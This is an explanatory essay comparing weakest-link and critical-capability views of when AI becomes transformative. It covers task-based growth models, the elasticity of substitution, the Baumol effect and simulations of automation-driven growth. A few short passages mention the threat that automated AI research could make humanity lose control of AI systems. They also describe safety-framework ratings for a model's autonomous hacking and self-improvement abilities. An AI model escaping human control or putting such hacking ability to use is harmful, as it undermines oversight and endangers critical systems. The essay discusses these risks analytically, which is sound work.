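# Weakest-link and critical-capability views of when AI becomes transformative

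## Two views of when AI becomes transformative

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about how much AI must be able to do before effects on that scale begin. Some hold that machines must first take over nearly every necessary task, because the tasks people still perform would hold back all the others. Others think a few abilities would be enough, and most often name the ability to do AI research. The disagreement matters mainly because AI systems' abilities are strikingly uneven and don't all improve at the same rate.

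GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, is a current example. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls it the best model in the world for scientists, citing record scores on tests of scientific work. The model is less steady on office work. On a test built from real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to an OpenAI figure reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

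A week after the launch, researchers at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, published a test of tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated runs and across all the variants in a family, the same five scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top score was GPT-6.2 Astra's, so even the best model available made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen.

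That figure is not its error rate on easy questions in general, because the DeepMind team kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which tilts the test towards known weak spots. The pattern of the failures is more informative than their number. Given several tries, the five leading models found a right answer in every family, so they mostly lack consistency. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text.

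In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, according to The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. He contrasted this pattern with human abilities, which tend to grow together from birth to adulthood. A more neutral term is an uneven capability profile. Karpathy's explanation for where models excel, set out in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, is that developers can train a model efficiently where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and much less efficiently where nobody has a clean measure of success, as in consulting. If he is right, making models bigger will not by itself remove the cause of the unevenness.

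It is still unclear which of these weaknesses AI must overcome before it greatly changes the world. Counting mugs may be a trivial skill, or it may be an example of the reliable perception that half the jobs in a hospital or a warehouse require.

### The two claims

On the weakest-link view, AI will not have transformative effects until machines perform nearly all necessary tasks, because the remaining tasks limit the whole. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay published in The Gradient when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, argues bluntly that AI must transform all the essential sectors of the economy and all the essential steps of innovation, or it will probably look like earlier inventions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) is slightly more lenient, writing that growth will accelerate only once automation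 has removed "the vast majority of the weak links". He notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

On the critical-capability view, automating a few pivotal abilities is enough to set off transformative effects, even while AI remains poor at much else. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI research could be such an ability, since AI systems that do it would build better systems, which would do it better still. They also expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, success in it is often easy to measure, and the companies that would automate it know the work firsthand. That fits Karpathy's account of where AI advances fastest. A model's tendency to miscount mugs would not prevent these effects, provided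 that AI research does not depend on counting them or that the improved models learn to do it.

The weakest-link claim concerns what is necessary and the critical-capability claim what is sufficient, and they conflict only when people apply them to the same effect. One can also hold both, believing that automated AI research would transform the world and that AI research will not take off until machines can do even the tasks in that field that are hardest to automate. The main calculation that Chan and colleagues draw on, for example, begins at full automation of AI research, when machines perform every task involved.

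Neither name belongs to an organised school. Both are descriptions, and many authors accept parts of each view. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. In a model that he built with Christopher Tonetti, one scenario has machines take over all tasks, and output then runs away towards infinity, as Balsinde (2026) records in a summary of a presentation of the model. The Gradient's essay does not rule out explosive growth either. On the other side, Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the process they describe:

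- new ideas become harder to find, and additional researchers duplicate each other's work;
- experiments need computing hardware, and training needs data;
- some research tasks may resist automation;
- some steps, such as long training runs, simply take time.

They concede that nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, or on how much those tasks would matter.

Because the two views share so much, the dispute is largely about how long the last tasks will remain unautomated and how much they will limit AI's effects until then. Expectations still differ widely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, describes very rapid progress in AI but modest effects on growth in the medium term. Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within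 a few years.

### Tasks, complements and bottlenecks

Both sides use what economists call a task model, which divides an economy, a firm or a research project into tasks, each performed by people or machines. Progress in AI moves tasks from people to machines, and the fraction that machines perform is the automated share. That fraction alone does not determine how much total output will rise, which also depends on how the tasks fit together.

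Tasks are complements when having more of one makes the others more valuable, so that a shortage of one limits the whole. They are substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another. The Gradient's essay illustrates complements with an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. Suppose half the workforce does each job, and people want the two products in fixed proportion. AI then makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't change construction. Almost all the writers can now move to construction, roughly doubling the number of buildings, while the few who stay behind easily double the number of think-pieces. The economy becomes about twice as large, and even infinitely fast writing would add almost nothing more.

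Construction has become the bottleneck, the task whose scarcity limits total output however abundant everything else is. Substitutes would ease it. For example, if factory-made panels could replace most of the labour on site, an economy short of builders could make panels instead. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, and much of the dispute is about its value.

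The same reasoning applies to research. The Gradient's essay describes a hypothetical science with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI does all the summarising, the next paper can't be finished until someone does the pipetting.

These examples explain the weakest-link view but are not evidence for it, because a model of a two-task economy with no substitutes assumes the bottleneck from the start. Whether a real economy or laboratory resembles that model is an empirical question. Real tasks also blur the line between what machines do and what people do. Kelly and colleagues point out that for many automated workflows and critical tasks, people can use a language model only if they are confident that it will finish without failures. If a model is right 97 times in 100, a person may still need to check all 100 results. The machine then does the original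 task, but people have a new task, checking, which can also become a bottleneck.

### Three yardsticks for "transformative"

The comparison with past revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was explaining why a grant-making organisation planned to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He also gave a more detailed definition, which covers several routes to such a transition. For instance, AI might speed up research on some other transformative technology, or the transition might come from surveillance or autonomous weapons. The original concept was therefore not purely economic, and it allowed for a single powerful ability to be enough.

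Readers have often taken the term to mean something smaller. Open Philanthropy found that most people who met its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was everywhere. *Defining unpacking transformative AI* documents the same ambiguity in AI policy, where some writers mean a change on the scale of electricity and others mean one on the scale of the industrial revolution. The Gradient's essay uses both senses, accepting that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, but hardly in the way that would make growth explode. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

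Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system's abilities, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to the world. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On the weakest-link view, a system could meet that definition and still be far from transformative, since "most" work is well short of nearly all.

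Comparing the two views requires saying which change in the world counts as transformative. Most of the debate uses one of three measures.

| Yardstick | What would count | Weakest-link claim | Critical-capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Income per person grows far faster than the 2 or 3 per cent a year of the leading economies | Growth stays near its old trend until machines do nearly all the work of production and invention | Automated research produces the inventions that lift growth, including those that automate the remaining work |
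| Pace of AI progress | Years of AI advances arrive within months or less | AI research speeds up only modestly while essential steps still wait for people | AI that is good enough at the central research tasks sets off an acceleration that feeds itself |
| Irreversible harm or loss of control | Damage that society cannot undo, or AI systems that people can no longer steer or stop | A dangerous project fails at whichever step AI cannot carry out | Great skill in one field, such as hacking, is enough |

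Economic growth is the easiest standard to measure. Jones puts US growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and according to The Gradient's essay the trend in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent per person. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the pace of AI progress. Such an explosion is a change within one industry, and it becomes transformative in Karnofsky's sense only if that industry's products change the world outside it. Harm is the hardest to measure in advance, because by the time anyone can observe an irreversible loss, it is too late to act.

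Jones holds the weakest-link view of growth but the opposite view of harm. He thinks that the weak links "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to one link can do great harm when the whole chain depends on it. A modern economy needs every link to produce its output, so breaking one may be enough to wreck it. For example, a malicious user with an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

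Chan and colleagues also give different answers for different outcomes. They think automated AI research could drastically accelerate AI progress and could cause humanity to lose control of AI systems. But they accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They differ from Jones on uneven progress. If AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general, they write, society may have more time to respond. Jones's example suggests that the narrow skill is already a danger. Both could be right if the early harm is limited, because it might then serve as a warning of a larger one.

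### "Critical" in company safety policies

The word "critical" has a separate meaning in AI companies' safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company evaluates dangerous abilities and which safeguards it needs before release. The framework covers areas including hacking, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

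A threshold of this kind triggers precautions. It is relevant to the harm yardstick, but it doesn't indicate whether the ability would change economic growth or the pace of AI progress. In the critical-capability view, a critical capability is one whose automation would set off transformative effects, whether or not any company lists it in a policy.

The two senses are closest in the category of AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which rates the newer model High in that category, one level below Critical. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to outside users. The rating means that OpenAI thinks the model needs stronger safeguards, and a model can receive it while people still do essential parts of AI research.

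## How much one unautomated task limits output

Most real tasks fit together less rigidly than the think-pieces and buildings in The Gradient's example. For instance, a firm short of lawyers can write simpler contracts. How much an unautomated task limits total output depends on how much room there is for such adjustments, which economists commonly describe with one of three rules.

### Three rules for combining tasks

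The harshest assumption about how tasks combine is the minimum rule, under which total output equals the output of the scarcest task. Suppose a furniture workshop does 100 units each of design and assembly, for a total output of 100. If software lets it do 1,000 units of design, output stays at 100 because the workshop can still assemble only 100.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a different rule in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and the qualities multiply. If a product takes ten steps and workers do each at 97 per cent quality, it keeps only 74 per cent of its full value. Machines that did nine of the steps perfectly would raise that to 97 per cent. Doing the tenth step at half quality would halve the product's value, however good the other nine were. Improving any step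 helps under Kremer's rule, which isn't true of the minimum rule. Value is still capped, because quality can't exceed 1 and doing more of the good steps doesn't repair a bad one.

Jones uses the Challenger seal as an example of a weak link, but his other examples are the supply chains that broke during Covid-19 and the ASML machines needed to make computer chips. Those are mostly shortages of quantity. The third rule, constant elasticity of substitution, deals with quantities and includes the minimum rule as an extreme case. For two equally important tasks it is:

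Y = (½·Y₁^ρ + ½·Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the relative price of one task falls by 1 per cent, buyers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. The table applies the rule to the workshop, keeping assembly at 100 units and changing only the amount of design.

| σ | No design | 100 units of design | 1,000 units | Unlimited design |
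|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum rule) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 316 | unlimited |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 433 | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so each task enters the sum as one divided by a power of its quantity. As design becomes abundant, its term approaches zero, and the remaining assembly term limits output. As design disappears, its term grows without limit and output falls to zero. So output is zero if any task is missing, and a finite amount of any task caps output however abundant the others are. When σ equals 1, a missing task still reduces output to zero, but no task imposes a cap. When σ is above 1, the workshop can produce output without any designers.

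Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this rule to a whole economy with many tasks and set σ at 0.3. They define a task by its purpose, so tilling the soil is one task whether the farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but there is little substitution between tasks. In the model, machines can therefore take over one task after another while the tasks left to people still limit total output.

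### The gain from infinite productivity

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks while everything else stayed the same. They derive this gain from one observable number, the share s of total spending that now goes to those tasks.

In a competitive economy, each group's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. The tasks about to be automated thus make up a fraction s of the sum, and all the other tasks make up 1 − s. With infinite productivity the first part falls to zero, as design did in the workshop, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Output is that sum raised to the power 1/ρ, which is the same as −σ/(1 − σ). Output therefore rises by a factor of

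(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9 per cent. At a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones simplified the result, saying that unlimited amounts of a task raise GDP by that task's share of GDP. This approximation works for small shares when σ is near 0.5, but it gives more than double the gain at his paper's preferred value.

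In the other, much more ambitious case, everything a remote worker could do at a computer becomes infinitely productive. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for such cognitive work, which makes it a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, this multiplies GDP by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.19. (They print a gain of 18 per cent, but the formula gives 19.) The result is very sensitive to σ, with GDP rising by 50 per cent at 0.5 and becoming 3.4 times as large at 0.75.

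The assumption of infinite productivity is less extreme than it sounds. With σ at 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise GDP by 14 per cent, and a tenfold increase would achieve nearly all of the 19 per cent gain that infinite productivity would bring. Under this rule, the size of the automated part of the economy matters far more than how far it exceeds human ability.

The limit on output can also be high enough to allow a substantial gain. Jones illustrates weak links with a chain of 20 links and says that making 17 of them infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the 20 links have equal cost shares and σ is 0.3, the formula gives an economy about 2.3 times its original size, which is a modest gain compared with infinite output but a large one for a real economy.

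### When the displaced workers move

In Jones and Tonetti's exercise, people whose tasks are automated stop contributing to output, whereas the writers in The Gradient's example moved to construction.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same kind of production rule, but their economy has a fixed stock of inputs, I, that can move to any task. All tasks are equally important, so the economy spreads its inputs evenly and output is proportional to I. AI then provides unlimited input on most tasks, leaving a fraction f that it can't do cheaply. All the original inputs move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets I/f.

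The unlimited tasks again drop out of the sum, which becomes f × (I/f)^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives I × f^(1/ρ − 1), and substituting for ρ shows that output has risen by a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

In one example, a tenth of the work cannot be automated (f is 10 per cent), and output rises a hundredfold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, output rises about 27-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rise of only about 2.7-fold at the same σ, even though it also leaves a tenth of the work unautomated, measured by cost share.

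Both derivations are correct. Their exponents differ by exactly 1, because 1/(1 − σ) equals σ/(1 − σ) plus 1, so the second answer is 1/f times the first. When f is one tenth, this factor reflects having ten times as many workers on each remaining task. The example economy in The Gradient's essay can be used to check both formulas, with σ = 0 and half the work left to people (f = 1/2). The first formula gives no gain if the writers stay idle, while the second gives the doubling the essay found if they move to the remaining work.

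| σ | Software, 2% of GDP | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 90% of the economy, workers idle | 90% of the economy, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

In their account of past growth, Jones and Tonetti credit automation with concentrating labour on fewer tasks, and they use the same exponent, 1/(1 − σ), as Erdil and Besiroglu. Workers also move between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth. The two hold labour in place only in their simple examples, which are the easiest to quote. In one of these, machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 times when σ is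 0.3. If all the workers from those tasks moved to the remaining 5 per cent, the gain would be about 72 times.

The right estimate depends on which workers and capital can move to the unautomated tasks, and how well they do them. Erdil and Besiroglu treat all inputs as interchangeable, so that a data centre or an accountant could do a plumber's work. A less extreme version of the cognitive-work case lets the displaced half of the labour force join the other half, while capital stays where it is. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's rule then gives a gain of 48 per cent, against 19 per cent if the displaced workers stay idle and 78 per cent if capital can move as well. Even the 48 per cent assumes that former office workers become as good at nursing and wiring as the people who already do those jobs. Until they have retrained, 19 per cent is probably the better estimate.

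When a very large share of tasks is automated, though, moving workers to the remaining tasks has a large effect on output. If only a tenth of tasks need people and workers can move freely, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives at least a tenfold gain, however small σ is. Output still has a ceiling, as the weakest-link view holds, but it is many times higher than current output.

Erdil and Besiroglu call the gain a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output after which growth need not stay high. They regard it as a weaker argument for explosive growth than their others, and they give several reasons for caution:

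- Real machines aren't infinitely productive. If AI only ever adds nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even under full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far too few to swamp the human workforce, though more and better chips would relax that limit.
- Nobody has good information about f. They see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25 per cent. At that value the 27-fold gain falls to about 7-fold.
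- The rise could take a long time. They define explosive growth as output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and a 27-fold increase meets that standard only if it takes less than about 12 and a half years.

Jones and Tonetti's version has an advantage on the second difficulty because it uses software's share of costs. National accounts record spending on software, whereas no statistical office counts the fraction of all tasks that AI can't do. But a cost share describes today's economy, and it will change as machines take over more work.

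### Evidence on the size of σ

Jones and Tonetti, like Erdil and Besiroglu, rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and do not measure how easily one task replaces another. The estimates describe how far firms shift towards machinery when it becomes cheaper relative to workers. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' (2022) review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025), and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021). Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020).

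All these values are below 1, which supports the idea of weak links, but they don't settle how much the links matter. If the true σ were 0.45, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by 39 per cent without any movement of workers. If it were 0.87, GDP would become 15 times as large. At the top of the range, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an absurd gain of nearly 50 million times when a tenth of tasks are left to people. They warn that assuming infinite input exaggerates the gains when σ is close to 1.

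Jones and Tonetti choose a value near the bottom because they treat estimates of substitution between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that are already automated, and they also automate some tasks that people used to do. The estimates capture both responses, but σ measures only how well tasks replace one another. This is a good argument against putting 0.87 straight into a task model, as readers of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation might, but it doesn't single out 0.3, because an upper limit of 0.7 is compatible with any lower value. Erdil and Besiroglu say that massive gains would be blocked only if ρ were below about −2, which corresponds to a σ of about one third, and they doubt that tasks are such strong complements. Jones and Tonetti's baseline is just below that threshold. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits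 to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical response to their paper, gives their value as 0.2, which would make the ceiling on output lower still.

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and the price of computing has collapsed. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have bought so much more of it that their total spending on it rose. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. A σ below 1 predicts a falling share, because buyers respond to a lower price by using more, but not enough to keep their spending up.

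This is probably the best single piece of evidence that an input can become extremely abundant without taking over the economy, but it doesn't determine σ. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, cheaper machines reduce capital's share of income while the automation of new tasks raises it, and the share going to computers is the net result of both. That share rose in the late 1990s even though computing was also getting rapidly cheaper then, perhaps because firms were using computers for many new tasks.

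AI may now be in a similar phase. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary study of how to measure AI in national accounts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate that the price of using leading models, adjusted for their growing ability, fell by 38.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. They also project that revenue from AI software and services will rise from $72 billion in 2025 to about $1.9 trillion in 2035. They stress that the projection is uncertain, and their price trend rests on only three years of data. If both trends continued, spending on AI would rise steeply while its price fell. That would be hard to explain with σ below 1 and a fixed list of tasks, so AI would have to be taking on new tasks. The number of new tasks could then matter as much as σ.

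Bontadini and colleagues also find problems with the income shares. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the accounts treat the payment as a running cost rather than as income from capital that the firm uses. This understates AI's importance in the industries that use it and biases estimates of σ there downwards. The error roughly cancels out across the whole economy, because the same payment appears as income of the cloud provider. It would therefore not explain the fall in the computer share, but it could distort estimates of σ based on the accounts of a hospital or a bank. Investment in AI is also concentrated in a few companies, and estimates that include them may mostly reflect how those companies work.

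Firms often need to reorganise before a new technology is useful, and until they do, they will appear to substitute less than they eventually can. Bontadini and colleagues consider their early estimates consistent both with weak links and with too little investment in reorganisation. Managers can remove a bottleneck caused by poor organisation by redesigning the work, but a task that only people can do will still limit output afterwards.

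All this evidence comes from earlier technologies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that values fitted to 40 or more years of history will stay constant as AI advances. He also questions the clean division between machine tasks and human tasks. People may do the bottleneck tasks with AI and get better at them. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the ceiling is proportional to the output of the remaining tasks, so if AI made people 50 per cent more productive at all of them, the ceiling would rise by 50 per cent whatever the value of σ. The computer share can't rule this out, because it measures what firms pay for computers, not how well people with computers do the rest of their work.

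Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity of substitution (σ) will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, which he expects around 2030 as general-purpose robots arrive. This overstates the point, because he expects other limits, such as energy, to remain, and σ would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. But people can build power stations faster than they can raise and train more workers, so the economy could grow much larger even if σ stayed just as low.

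## What weak links do to economic growth over time

The formulas of Jones and Tonetti and of Erdil and Besiroglu describe a single jump in which machines master a fixed group of tasks. Actual automation goes on for decades. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already do and take on a few more each year, so the ceiling on output rises. How fast it rises depends heavily on the tasks that improve slowest, an effect economists first explained using the example of musicians.

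### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when the piece was written. Manufacturing had meanwhile become far more productive, and wages had risen with it. Concert halls had to pay musicians more too, or they would have found other work, so concerts became expensive compared with factory goods. Through this process, called the Baumol effect, work whose productivity rises slowly takes up a growing share of spending, as long as people keep buying it when its relative price rises.

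Weak links slow economic growth over time. Suppose half of all spending goes to work whose productivity rises by 4 per cent a year, and half to work that never improves. Economy-wide productivity then rises by 2 per cent a year. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the improving work's share of spending shrinks as that work gets cheaper. Once its share falls to a quarter, economy-wide productivity rises by only 1 per cent a year, even though the productivity of the improving work still rises by 4 per cent.

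Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated AI as the latest form of automation and argued that whatever is essential yet hard to improve limits growth, however well the economy does everything else. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, machines and people never get better at a given task, and tasks pass from people to machines at a pace set outside the model. Output still grows, partly because people can concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks they still do.

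But the same paper also allows for explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people. Once machines do all the work, more output means more machines, which produce still more output and ideas, and no scarce human input slows growth.

In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu added machines that improve over time to models of automation. They found that growth can stay steady while automation is far from complete, because two forces offset each other. Automating new tasks raises the share of income that goes to capital, while better machines lower it through the Baumol effect. That may be why a century and a half of inventions did not speed up US growth. The blog Conversable Economist suggests that electricity, antibiotics, computers and other inventions were perhaps needed just to keep growth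 at 2 per cent.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti set out to measure these forces. The version of their paper from March 2026, which they still call preliminary, tries to explain the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and capital. In US private business it averaged 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They divide it up like this:

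productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus growth from other sources, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

This equation has no term for the act of automating a task. A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

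To estimate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle perform. They then had it estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals. Averaging these estimates, they found that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

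Jones and Tonetti calculate from output per worker and labour's share of income that labour became 2.3 per cent more productive a year. Concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks would alone have raised labour's productivity by 1.7/(1 − σ) per cent a year, which is 2.4 per cent when σ is 0.3. That leaves about −0.1 per cent a year for the baseline, so all the growth has to come from the machines' lead. Since capital received 35 per cent of income on average, the lead must have been about 3.6 percentage points a year.

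The baseline was at most −0.1 and the lead at least 3.6, assuming that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. The result that people barely improved excludes the effect of better education, which the official statistics have already subtracted. As an illustration, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

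They then imagine that firms stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates. At least 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by only about 12 per cent, instead of 140 per cent.

The Baumol effect explains the loss. In this imagined economy, the tasks that machines do become cheaper every year, and machines take on no new ones. With σ at 0.3, the ratio of capital's income to labour's falls by more than 8 per cent a year. By 2023, capital's share of income would have shrunk from 35 per cent to essentially zero, and the machines' rapid improvement would have affected almost nothing that people spent money on.

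The mechanism is more convincing than the estimate of lost growth. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead could have been as small as 0.1 points a year, and human improvement and other sources could explain nearly all the growth. The paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The loss also depends on σ. It falls to 57 per cent when σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent when σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950.

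Jones and Tonetti acknowledged this problem in the January 2026 version, where they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and found that essentially all the growth would have vanished. Balsinde, summarising a talk they gave in February, records their answer as "around half". The results also vary by industry. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated half of productivity growth in retail and software and 57 per cent in car-making, but only 20 per cent in computer manufacturing. These losses built up over only the 30 years of industry data (1987 to 2017), whereas the 87 per cent figure for all private business covers 73 years.

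### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper turns this account into a model of the future, with a feedback loop:

1. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas.
2. Ideas improve machines a great deal and people slightly. A stock of ideas that is 1 per cent larger makes machines 4.1 per cent better in the slower simulation, but people only 0.5 per cent better.
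3. Better machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, including tasks in research, and take them over.
4. Output rises, so research spending rises too.

Ideas also get harder to find. When the stock of ideas doubles, a given amount of research produces only a quarter as many new ones. Jones and Tonetti combine these effects in one number, Φ. If output rises by 1 per cent, the additional research and automation eventually raise output per person by a further Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round of this feedback is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate, but if Φ is above 1, each round is larger and growth explodes.

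They run the model under two assumptions about machines. The first is that AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. The second is that every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
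| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

Income could not actually become infinite, because something the equations leave out, such as land or energy, would run short first. The important result is that the explosion takes about 40 years even with a Φ of 2, because machines must first take over tasks that people still do. If machines took over 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, as they did in the computer industry, people would still do about 4 per cent of all tasks after 40 years. The feedback shortens the delay somewhat by raising the rate of automation.

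The faster simulation puts the explosion in 2060, but it starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, a rate that the world's leading economy has never sustained. So rather than a forecast from today's economy, the result is better read as an estimate that an explosion would come some 40 years after all machines began to improve like computers. If that improvement began in 2030, the explosion would come in about 2070.

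The numbers are also still changing. In January the slower simulation put income 19 per cent above trend in 2060. In May 2026 Jones showed newer results in which growth in the faster simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Those revisions are small compared with the gap between the two simulations, which comes from a single assumption about how fast machines improve.

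The slower simulation is also sensitive to the value of Φ. When Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 per cent a year. Long-run growth is therefore 19 per cent a year with Φ at 0.95, although the economy takes a very long time to get there, and 9 per cent with Φ at 0.9. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for calculating Φ from the automation rate. If that rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, Φ would be near 0.57 and long-run growth about 1.3 per cent, lower than today's. So the claim that automation will make growth accelerate at all depends on the same uncertain measurement as the claim about the past.

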